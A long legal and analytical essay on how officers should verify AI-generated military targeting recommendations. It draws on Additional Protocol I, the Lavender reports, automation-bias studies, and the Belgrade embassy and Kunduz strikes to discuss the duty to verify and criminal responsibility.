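If explanations help so little, perhaps the officer should learn to judge the system as one judges a colleague. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that experienced people notice what matters in a situation in ways that no rule captures, and that they can use the same ability to learn what an opaque system does well and which signs show that it is near its limits. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes a similar case for trust that comes from a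 "feel" for a system in many contexts.

Wood and Rebera say that a commander should by default avoid opaque systems, and should hand work over to them only if doing it unaided would exhaust the judgement needed for later decisions. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and stress use up. On their account, a commander who has delegated properly should have almost none left at the end of the day, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This seems risky, because the last recommendations of a shift would go to someone with hardly any judgement left to assess them, and that tired commander would also have to notice that the supply was running out.

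They also describe a case where opacity does no harm. A system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator watches the video, sees no weapon and stops there. The operator needed no explanation because the footage showed that the system was wrong. The house is a harder case, since a house with a command post on its upper floor may look like any other from above.

The same difficulty affects the officer's experience. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it develops only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and people can practise with good feedback. A dog handler usually finds out within minutes whether the bag contained anything. An officer who approves a strike may see a collapsed roof on the next day's imagery and never learn who was inside.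 If the officer refuses the strike, there may be no follow-up at all.

Missing feedback can also make the system seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the officer approves strikes on all 100 marked houses in the invented town, 70 of which are civilian, and only one mistake in ten comes to light. The officer hears of seven mistakes and may conclude that the system is right 93 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. More strikes with the same missing feedback would only make the officer more confident in the wrong figure.

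Armed forces can reduce the problem by investigating what their strikes hit, but Military Times, citing Politico, reported that US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had been cut from ten people to one. Wood and Rebera also observe that developers may retrain and replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it, and what an officer has learned to expect from the old version may be wrong for the new one.

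Officers can still develop practical judgement about a system in training. Instructors could show them several hundred past cases whose true status is known, ask for a decision on each and reveal the answer immediately. The officers might learn that the system often misjudges farmyards. They would have to repeat some of this training after every update, and their experience would still cover only the kinds of building in the exercise. But they would find out what each building was, which they cannot do when nobody investigates a strike.

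### What the officer could check

Among the possible explanations, a list of the original reports gives the officer the most to check, provided that it shows their dates and origins and that the officer can open them. Suppose that the list for the house contains these three invented entries:

- drone video from 02:10 last night, with three lorries in the yard
- a call intercepted eleven days ago, located to within 40 metres
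- an informant's report from nine days ago of a headquarters in this street

The officer can open the video and see whether the men are unloading radio equipment or sacks of flour. The 40 metres may include the house next door. An analyst may know whether the informant saw the headquarters or only heard about it from someone on the intercepted call. The officer can look for these facts about the house without knowing how the system weighed the three reports.

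The other explanations can help if they lead to the same kind of question. Points for a transmitter give the officer a reason to ask whether it is still sending, and a heatmap may draw attention to a corner of the roof. A written rationale is useful only if each factual sentence refers to a report the officer can open, because otherwise it gives the officer nothing more to check.

A list of sources can contain only what somebody collected, and a system that lists only the reports in favour of a strike will leave out a patrol's report of a family carrying in shopping. The software should therefore also show contrary reports, and mark any that the officer lacks clearance to read. An officer with two minutes to decide can't read forty reports, so someone would have to select from them, and the selection could mislead.

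The list may also show that there is nothing to check. If it contains only patterns of phone calls between the residents and their neighbours, the officer learns that nobody has reported seeing anything military at the house.

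## Checking a recommendation before approving it

Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides upon an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. If the officer can open the reports behind the label, this duty determines how many the officer must open and what else to look for. The duty also applies to the people who chose the system and its settings, who usually had far more time than the officer.

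### What "everything feasible" requires

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners and commanders to verify that the target is not civilian, that it has no special protection and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. An officer who confirms a system's report of soldiers in a building must still find out whether they are patients in a clinic. Wolf thinks the rule is probably part of customary law in both international and civil wars, in which case it also binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

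A commander must make only "feasible" checks to verify a target, and so may consider a check's military disadvantages, such as a slower operation, more risk to the force's own troops or a target that gets away. On Wolf's reading, a check is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs those disadvantages. Most other rules on attacks make no such allowance. For example, a commander may not bomb a civilian house because sparing it would hinder the operation.

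Wolf imagines a precaution that would halve a system's errors but delay its use. If 20 of every 100 people the system marks are civilians, the precaution removes ten of them from the list. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it removes one civilian for every 200 people marked. The law might require the delay in the first case but not in the second. An armed force therefore has to know the system's error rate to know which other precautions the law requires, and Wolf treats measuring that rate as a precaution too. A force that has never measured it would find it hard to argue that a further check would do too little good.

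This balancing gives commanders wide discretion. There is no agreement on how many minutes of delay a civilian life is worth, and a commander who prizes speed may decide that nearly every check takes too long. But many checks impose little burden. The officer can watch a short video in a minute, and if the house will still be there in an hour, the delay causes hardly any military disadvantage. The difficult disputes concern more burdensome checks, such as sending a patrol to look.

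### Who has to verify

After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. According to its 2000 report, which Wolf quotes, a commander must set up an "effective intelligence gathering system" that collects and evaluates information on potential targets. The commander must also direct the forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations.

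The report was advice to a prosecutor, so it carries less weight than a judgment. Still, it treats verification as something a commander must organise in advance. An officer who has no analyst to telephone and no drone to send may have done everything feasible even if they relied on the label alone, but the commander who set up the post that way may have failed to do everything feasible.

NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the same campaign because those responsible mistook it for a different building. Nobody thought the embassy itself was a military objective. Wolf adds the example of a factory that lawyers have carefully confirmed as a military objective. To protect the pilots, the headquarters orders an attack from very high altitude, and the pilots hit a similar-looking civilian factory instead. The officer in this report's example likewise has to check that the house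 on the screen is the house in the reports.

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where somebody can make a mistaken strike more or less likely. With a decision-support system, that includes choosing the system over slower human analysts, choosing the features it looks for and setting the threshold. Wolf calls many of these features proxies. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that, usually a reliable one. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system may combine many weaker signs, such as frequent changes of telephone, each of which also fits many civilians. Somebody has to find out how reliably the combination identifies fighters before anyone relies on it.

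Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who selected some features two years ago arguably did neither. Wolf answers that the rule could not protect civilians if carelessness at one stage could undo careful work at another. This argument is convincing for a headquarters that adopts a system for a campaign, because it is planning to attack things the system will mark. The argument is less convincing as a basis for a personal duty on the engineer, but a headquarters that uses the engineer's choices without examining them has not done everything feasible.

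### The order of the checks

The Protocol doesn't specify an order for checking a target. It makes sense to start with the quickest check that could settle the matter.

The first things to check are the date and origin of the data. Of the three hypothetical reports on the house, only last night's video is recent. It shows three lorries outside, but so might a video of many houses near a farm or a shop. The two older reports don't pinpoint the house, and suggest at most that there was a headquarters somewhere nearby more than a week ago. Databases can keep an entry long after a building has changed hands, and checks failed before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

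The officer then needs a second source that does not depend on the first. A drone crew could look for guards, cables or an antenna, or a patrol that passed the house this morning could describe what it saw. The value of this step depends almost entirely on whether the two sources are really independent, as the figures below show.

The officer needs to search deliberately for signs of civilian use, such as washing on a line, a shop sign or a queue of people with children, because software that looks for military patterns may not record them. The time of day also matters. If two minutes of video from three in the morning show no children, that is almost no evidence about who is asleep inside. Wolf doubts that an operator under time pressure could retrace how a complex system reached its answer. He thinks it more realistic for the operator to look at the proposed target and some of the data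 behind it and judge whether the answer looks right. The operator can also consider features that the system has not used, which will often include signs of ordinary family life. If the officer finds both a command post and a family, the question becomes whether the strike would be proportionate.

Next, the officer should find out whether anyone has objected. An analyst may have rejected the same house last week, or a lawyer may have asked for better evidence and never received it. The objection may be wrong, but the officer needs to know the reason for it and whether anyone answered it. Earlier objections matter more when software can nominate the same building repeatedly. If each review wrongly passes 5 per cent of civilian buildings, a civilian house that goes through five separate reviews has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once. A rejected house should come back only with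 new evidence and with the earlier rejection attached.

If doubt remains after these checks, the officer must presume that the house is civilian. The officer can still investigate it by keeping a drone overhead, asking for another source or putting the house on a watch list. A delay will often do little harm and produce the missing evidence. The duty to cancel or suspend a mistaken attack continues after approval, so someone should look at the house again shortly before the aircraft releases its weapon.

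### Why the second source has to be independent

In the first invented town, the system gave 180 correct and 98 wrong "yes" answers. Suppose analysts check all 278 buildings with drone video that the system did not use, and the check passes 95 per cent of the real military objectives and 5 per cent of the civilian buildings. It then passes 171 real objectives and about 5 civilian buildings, so the share of buildings that are real military objectives rises from 65 to about 97 per cent.

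Now suppose the analysts look up each building in the same database the system took its information from. If the database wrongly lists a resident's telephone as a militant's, the analysts will find the same wrong entry. Suppose this check also passes 95 per cent of the real objectives, but 90 per cent of the civilian buildings. It then passes 171 real objectives and about 88 civilian buildings, so about 66 per cent of the buildings it passes are real objectives, barely better than with no check. The records of the two checks could still have the same form and the same signature.

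The reason is easiest to see in odds. A check multiplies the odds that a marked building is a military objective by

share of real objectives that pass ÷ share of wrongly marked buildings that pass

The drone check multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, and the database check multiplies them by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. A reviewer of any rank who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

| Buildings the system marked | Correct before any check | After the independent check | After checking the same database |
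|---|---|---|---|
| First town, all 278 | 65% | 97% | 66% |
| First town, the 100 houses | 30% | 89% | 31% |
| Second town, about 118 | 15% | 77% | 16% |

The independent check helps most where the label alone is least reliable. But in the second town, nearly a quarter of the buildings that passed the check would still be civilian, so an officer there might need a third source.

A 5 per cent pass rate for civilian buildings is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The 98 wrongly marked buildings looked military to the system, perhaps because they had lorries in the yard or a mast on the roof, and a drone crew may draw the same wrong conclusion from the same features. A check that uses a different sensor is not independent of the system if the same features would mislead both. If the drone check passed 30 per cent of these 98 buildings instead of 5 per cent, only about 85 per cent of the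 approved targets would be correct.

Sources can also depend on each other in ways the file doesn't show. An analyst's note may cite an older recommendation from the same software, or an ally's report may come from a shared database. An additional source adds little if it would probably exist even if the first one were wrong, so the officer can ask this about each one.

Even the good check wrongly rejects nine of the 180 real objectives. If one of those is a rocket store, people may die as a result. This is a reason to review doubtful rejections when there is time, but it does not justify approving the 93 civilian buildings that the check correctly rejected.

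### What is known about Lavender

The fullest public account of how people checked an AI system's targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. By their account, the army checked a sample of the system's results, found them 90 per cent accurate and then approved wide use of its lists, which at one point named up to 37,000 people.

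According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers giving that approval early in the war did not have to examine thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Wolf explains that the army reportedly knew of no female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A second program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted operators when a targeted man had arrived home.

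If this is accurate, the check added only a little to what the system had already established. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked and that a fifth of those were women. The check would remove 740 names and raise the share correctly marked from 90 to about 92 per cent. It could not detect that a man had been marked because he had taken over a militant's old phone, a mistake that a system built on phone data could easily make.

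The sample offers limited reassurance because the reviewers may have judged the names using the same intelligence as the system, and so repeated its mistakes. Even if the average was accurate, only checking each name could show which people should not have been on the list.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that it does not list "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that a trained analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, a person's presence in the database can never be the sole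 basis for an attack.

The statement describes the analyst's check most fully for Habsora, the system known in English as Gospel. The analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of a suggestion, using the sources behind it and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". That wording may allow an analyst to read only the reports behind the suggestion. Judging by the figures above, such a check might achieve very little, though a careful reader could still find a mistake in those reports that the software had missed.

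The two accounts conflict less than the denials suggest. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them "at least partially consonant", since in both the software makes the first selection from the data before a person becomes involved. According to the article in the AI Incident Database, the military had acknowledged in November 2023 "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The accounts differ mainly on what the analysts did next. A written procedure can require a thorough examination, but it doesn't show that tired analysts carried one out. Testimony from a few anonymous officers is also too limited to establish what happened in every unit.

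In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. An NZ Herald article based on interviews with more than a dozen people reports that Israel had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and that some people believe automation made this possible by producing targets so quickly. If that is what happened, the mistakes came more from policy than from careless analysts.

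No one has confirmed how long the checks usually took, how many people the army attacked with no evidence beyond Lavender's rating, or how the reviewers decided which names in the sample were correct. The Israeli military could probably answer all three questions from its internal records.

### How well people check

People relied too heavily on targeting machines before those machines used machine learning. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire shootings, one of a British Tornado, that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the shootings partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Established practice also favoured the automated settings. Having crews present was not enough to stop the machine's errors, but two accidents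 with technology that old cannot show how often people would miss a modern system's mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test how people respond to advice about military targets. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Except in a control condition, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

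Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every one right. An officer with little experience of judging houses from the air may therefore be especially inclined to follow the label.

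These figures count all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure influence more than error. Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error when they ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a participant could see from the picture whether the advice was right.

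Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for practice scores, background in AI and other factors. Training may well help, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, partly because the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

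The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted. The "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often as the other, though in real life it would usually be sensible to trust a tested source more. A supplier's assurance could make well-trained officers more trusting even if the system is no better, which is one more reason to give them the actual test results.

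People can also distrust good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that this was far more common than following wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the problem, because people were counted as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI gave the same answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

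Distrusting a system when it is right can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An officer who overrules the machine is therefore not always protecting civilians. If the screen showed "no" for the house and the officer wanted to bomb it anyway, the "no" would deserve at least as much attention as a "yes".

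The experiments probably make checking look easier than it is. Every participant identified the aircraft before seeing the advice, so each had an opinion to defend. The officer sees the red outline first and may never form a separate view. Participants could also compare the aircraft with a guide, but no guide shows what a house with a command post inside looks like. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, because there is less to keep them alert. Improving the classifier could therefore make its users worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

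An armed force can act on these findings fairly easily. It can have an analyst describe the house from the video before learning what the system concluded. It can also mix known civilian buildings into the recommendations, record how many its reviewers approve, and remove them all before any reach an aircraft. This would show what share of wrong recommendations the force's own check fails to catch.

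### When there is no time to check

Some checks are infeasible. If a crew in the yard is loading a rocket and will fire within two minutes, the officer cannot wait for a second drone or telephone the analyst who wrote the file. But the officer can see the rocket, which is strong evidence that does not depend on the label.

The position is different if the officer is hurrying because forty more recommendations are due before dawn, since the enemy did not set that deadline. The enemy does not choose the system's threshold either, and a looser threshold can reduce the time for each check as much as an emergency can. In the first invented town, the stricter setting produced 130 "yes" answers and the looser one 278. An officer who reviews them all in an eight-hour shift has about 3.7 minutes for each under the stricter setting and 1.7 minutes under the looser one. Whoever loosened the threshold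 more than halved the time for each check and also made careful checks more necessary, because the added cases are the least certain.

RUSI suggests that the reported hurry over Lavender's targets probably came from a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to create or approve large numbers of targets. A headquarters controls at least the pressure, and it can reduce fatigue with more staff or fewer strikes. At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or about 39 working days for a team of twenty.

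Commanders can reasonably object that trained analysts are scarce in a war, that the same people may be needed to warn of incoming attacks, and that a militant left alive this week may kill someone next week. Wolf accepts that needing more operators, or more time per target, is a military burden that counts in judging whether a check is feasible. If the law ignored such limits, it would require more of a small army than it could do.

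A shortage of analysts can be a reason to approve fewer strikes, not only to check each one less. The software may also have eased the shortage. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System and about twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. A force that saves so much labour finding targets would struggle to explain why it had no one available to verify them.

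The Protocol's text does not expressly say whether a force may rely on time pressure it created. On the better reading, the answer depends on whose conduct is being judged. A court judging the officer on shift should treat the queue as one of the circumstances and consider what he or she could practicably do within it. But the queue resulted from planning by the people who set the threshold, the quota and the staffing. The duty to verify applied to them while they planned, so they cannot treat the officer's 1.7 minutes as a circumstance outside their control.

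The officer can also decline to approve a strike, which takes no longer than approving it. Before deciding, the officer can ask what would happen if the strike waited an hour. If a rocket would be fired in that time, people may die. If the queue would only grow longer, the officer has time to open the video and should tell the headquarters that the queue is too long. A headquarters can prevent such queues by giving each officer only as many recommendations as he or she can properly check. At twelve minutes each, an officer can check forty in an eight-hour shift, so the 278 in the first town would need seven officers for one shift or one officer for seven shifts.

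## What "trusting the system" means in law

Suppose the officer approves the strike, and the house turns out to have been a family home. An investigator asks why the officer approved it, and the officer answers, "I trusted the system." That answer could describe very different kinds of conduct.

Officers verify a recommendation when they check that particular answer, for example by opening last night's video of the yard. They rely on the system when they act on its known record, such as test results for houses in this province. They trust it, in the sense used here, when they act without checking the answer or knowing the record. Philosophers often use "trust" more strictly. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. On her usage, nobody can trust a classifier, and an officer who says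 they trusted one is talking as if the software could share the blame.

Trust in a source has no legal effect of its own. Additional Protocol I imposes a duty to verify, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has rules on intent and knowledge. The investigator must therefore establish what the officer believed about the house, on what information, and how carefully the officer checked it. Depending on the answers, "I trusted the system" may be a good defence or close to an admission of guilt.

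### Reasonable reliance and negligence

An officer relies reasonably on the system's answer if a reasonable commander with the same information and time could have acted on it. Suppose an officer attacked a house that the system had marked as a target. The officer knew that the system had wrongly marked only two of 640 civilian houses in tests nearby. A patrol had reported armed guards at the door that morning, and recent video showed no sign of a family. The guards had since left, and a family was indoors. The officer was wrong about the house, but probably broke neither the rule on distinction nor the duty to verify.

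The committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia gave some support to relying on a system's track record. It wrote that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. But the committee was talking about a whole system of precautions, not a decision about one building. An officer who knows that the software is good on warehouses and poor on houses can't defend a strike on a house by citing the software's overall success rate.

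Negligence is failing to see a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have seen. Suppose the test page warns against using the system in snow, it is snowing, and the officer never read the page. The officer sincerely believed the label, but the belief was unreasonable and the attack probably breached the duty to verify. Negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but the officer's own military law may punish it.

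*The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) argues that negligence in intelligence work has too few consequences. It opens with an Israeli strike in November 2019 that killed a family of eight at Deir al-Balah in Gaza. The army had designated the site as militant infrastructure, did not review that designation, and never checked for civilians. Lubin argues that calling such an error a mistake makes it seem unavoidable, and then defensible. He wants states to owe a duty of care and to compensate victims when they breach it. That would help the family's relatives without making every careless analyst criminally liable.

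### Recklessness, wilful blindness and intent

Recklessness, which a UN mission found in the Minab school strike, means going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk. Unlike negligence, it requires the person to have noticed the risk. Suppose the officer has read the page, sees snow on the roof in the live picture, knows that the system is unreliable in snow, and approves anyway because the shift is nearly over. The aircraft could have waited, so nothing justified the risk. If a crew had been preparing to fire rockets from the yard, approving despite the same doubt about the label might not have been reckless.

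Measuring a system's errors makes recklessness easier to prove. In the first of the invented towns, only 30 of the 100 marked houses were military objectives. An officer who knows this knows that any marked house is probably civilian, while an officer who was never told may at worst be negligent. A headquarters worried about prosecutions might conclude that not measuring the errors is safer.

That conclusion is risky, because courts in several countries treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court set out a test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An officer might meet this test by telling an analyst not to send a video of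 the yard because the officer suspects it shows children. An officer who was merely too busy to open the video would not.

Intent is the easiest of these to define. Suppose the officer has watched the video, concluded that the building is an ordinary home, and wants it destroyed anyway to punish the town. The red outline is then only a pretext. A system that marks many houses will provide many pretexts, and a log that records only "recommended" and "approved" would look the same if the officer had reasonably relied on the system.

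### Mistake of fact

Under article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or, in an international armed conflict, against civilian objects. An officer who honestly believed that a civilian house was a command post did not intend to attack a civilian object, so the mistake defeats that charge.

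Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The ICC may therefore acquit an officer whose belief was absurd, although the more absurd the belief, the harder it will be to convince the judges that the officer held it. The attack itself may still have been unlawful.

Saying "I trusted the system" does not establish even an honest mistake. An officer who approved the strike without forming any view about the house had no mistaken belief about it. An officer who thought that a label from an approved system was all the law required made a mistake of law, which is normally no excuse under article 32. In both cases the prosecution must still prove intent, which it may be unable to do.

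### Why the two courts set different thresholds

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks on civilians grave breaches, which states must prosecute, if the attacker acts "wilfully". Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, that word covers recklessness, meaning that a person accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. The ICTY's statute did not define the mental element of unlawful attacks, so the judges in *Galić* looked to treaties and custom and adopted this reading. They also wrote that the attacker must have known, or should have known, that the victims were civilians. "Should have known" sounds like negligence, which they had just excluded, so the judgment is less clear than people sometimes assume.

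The committee on NATO's bombing applied the same threshold of "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence". In April 1999 NATO aircraft attacked a convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing 70 to 75 civilians. Marchant recounts in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz* that the pilots became uneasy because the convoy did not look like earlier ones. Their doubts led a slower aircraft to check, and the attacks stopped once it reported civilian vehicles. The committee found that neither the aircrew nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face charges.

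Article 30 of the ICC's statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Lubanga* in 2007, ICC judges accepted that consciously running a risk could be enough. Other ICC judges rejected this in *Bemba* in 2009, partly because "will occur" describes something close to certainty and because the statute's negotiators had considered a provision on recklessness and dropped it. Later judgments have required virtual certainty.

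The narrower reading fits the words better, and nearly every attack in a town involves some risk to civilians. But an officer who knew the label was probably wrong may be guilty under the ICTY's test and not the ICC's.

| What the officer knew about the house | "Wilful" as in *Galić*? | Intent and knowledge under article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Good test results, guards at the door, no sign of a family | No | No |
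| Nothing of the warning about snow, having never read the page | No | No |
| The warning about snow, and that it was snowing | Probably | Probably not |
| That there was a video, refused because it probably showed children | Probably | Unsettled |
| That it was an ordinary home | Yes | Yes |

The virtual certainty standard is harder to apply to long lists of targets. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 100 buildings from a group in which 92 per cent of the labels are right. No single strike is virtually certain to be a mistake. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 labels are right is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 per cent, so the commander can be almost sure of hitting at least one civilian building. That near-certainty cannot be enough for guilt, because it would make a war criminal of anyone who fought a long campaign on good intelligence. Article 30 therefore probably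 has to apply to each attack separately. Yet a commander who approved all 100 marked houses in the first town, knowing that about 70 were family homes, could hardly claim that the strikes on those homes were unrelated mistakes. A prosecutor might do better to charge the whole operation as an indiscriminate attack.

### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign, killing three people and injuring about 15. The planners meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The director of the CIA gave the fullest official explanation in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

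Everyone involved relied on a set of coordinates. The CIA had the intended target's street address, but none of the three maps it used showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate location, and mistakenly picked the embassy, some 300 metres away. The nomination was reviewed at three CIA meetings, where nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning, so reviewers at two military headquarters assumed that the location was accurate, and the misidentification, in Tenet's words, "took on the mantle of fact".

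Other people could have corrected the mistake. American officials who had visited the embassy knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. The databases still listed it at an address four miles away, which it had left in 1996. The reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database, so they could not tell that both were wrong. One intelligence officer, who heard of the nomination by chance, remembered that the agency was a block away and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. The staff he spoke to thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target.

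The ICTY committee recommended no investigation. It thought the aircrew were not responsible because others had given them the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had misinformed them. It did not consider whether the people who produced and checked the coordinates had been reckless. On Tenet's account they were careless, since none of them suspected that the building was an embassy. But the committee worked only from documents, and its opinion is not an acquittal. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* cites European press reports in which NATO sources alleged that the strike was deliberate. Tenet denied this.

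The United States paid China $28 million and the victims and their families $4.5 million. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The file did not note that the location was approximate. Such a note might have prompted someone to look again, and the officer's red outline also lacks one.

### The tankers at Kunduz

Colonel Georg Klein commanded the German base at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. On the evening of 3 September 2009 he learned that insurgents had hijacked two NATO fuel tankers, which were stuck on a sandbank. Earlier intelligence had warned of a vehicle attack on the base, and he feared that the insurgents would use the tankers for it. At 1:49 a.m. he ordered two American jets to bomb them.

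An American bomber crew had earlier seen many people with small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. The jets' infrared pictures showed people but not whether they were armed. To find out whether any of them were civilians, Klein depended largely on one informant, who could reportedly see the sandbank and spoke through an interpreter. According to Marchant, the Germans had him contacted at least seven times that night, and each time the answer was that only insurgents were there. The interpreter may actually have said that the people were "all involved", which could have meant only that they were all taking fuel.

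The pilots had doubts. They repeatedly asked to fly low over the sandbank as a show of force, a tactic used in Afghanistan to scatter people near a target, but those on the ground refused. One pilot told the other that something didn't feel right. They went ahead partly because the controller on the ground might have had more information. Soon after the bombs fell, the crew of a surveillance aircraft with much better sensors told them it could try to come and help. Marchant argues that Klein had a duty at least to ask for such help beforehand, since the tankers were stuck and his forces could watch them.

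Reported death tolls range from 14 to 142, and most of the dead were civilians, according to Opinio Juris' *Germany before the European Court of Human Rights* (2020). Two brothers, aged about 12 and 8, were among those killed. A German parliamentary inquiry found that probably more than 80 innocent civilians died. The inquiry also found new facts about the informant that the prosecutor's note had left out, according to *Compensation for collateral damage?*.

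The German authorities did not find Klein at fault. The Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal case in April 2010 (Generalbundesanwalt, *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010)). The prosecutor judged the order by what Klein could know at the time, as under the Rendulic rule, and found that he had done all the reconnaissance that was practicable. A civil court rejected a claim for compensation in 2016 (Open Society Justice Initiative, *Hanan v. Germany*). The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2021, but the complaint concerned the investigation, not the strike (ICRC, *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* (2021)).

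NATO's investigators were more critical. In a leaked passage of their secret report, they called reliance on one human source "inadequate to evaluate the various conditions and factors" in such a difficult area. They may have been applying NATO's directives, which were stricter than the law. As Marchant notes, the law sets no minimum number of sources.

Klein seems far from having intended to harm civilians, and his repeated calls to the informant suggest that he cared whether any were there. The best evidence against him is that he refused a low pass, which would have had little downside and given everyone a chance to run. Marchant also criticises the German view that Klein, having concluded that no civilians were there, had no further duty to choose a method of attack that would spare them. On that view, an officer who has accepted a label could skip the precautions that would limit the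 harm if the label were wrong.

### Three views on relying on an output

The Israeli military treats the output of its systems as another piece of intelligence. The Cove quotes the military's statement that they are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The best argument for this position is that the law does not rank sources. Klein could lawfully use an informant he could not inspect, and officers use satellite images without understanding the sensor. Excluding a useful source because of how it works internally would leave commanders with less information, which could also lead to civilian deaths.

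A system's label is a conclusion drawn from other sources, and once people accept it, they may interpret everything else in light of it. In May 1999, a NATO pilot at Koriša in Kosovo saw the silhouettes of vehicles at night, at a place that had been identified in earlier intelligence as a command post. He bombed it, and as many as 87 civilians died, most of them refugees. Without that intelligence, the silhouettes would have meant very little. Treating the system's output as one source among several is sound only if analysts also weigh evidence that could count against it.

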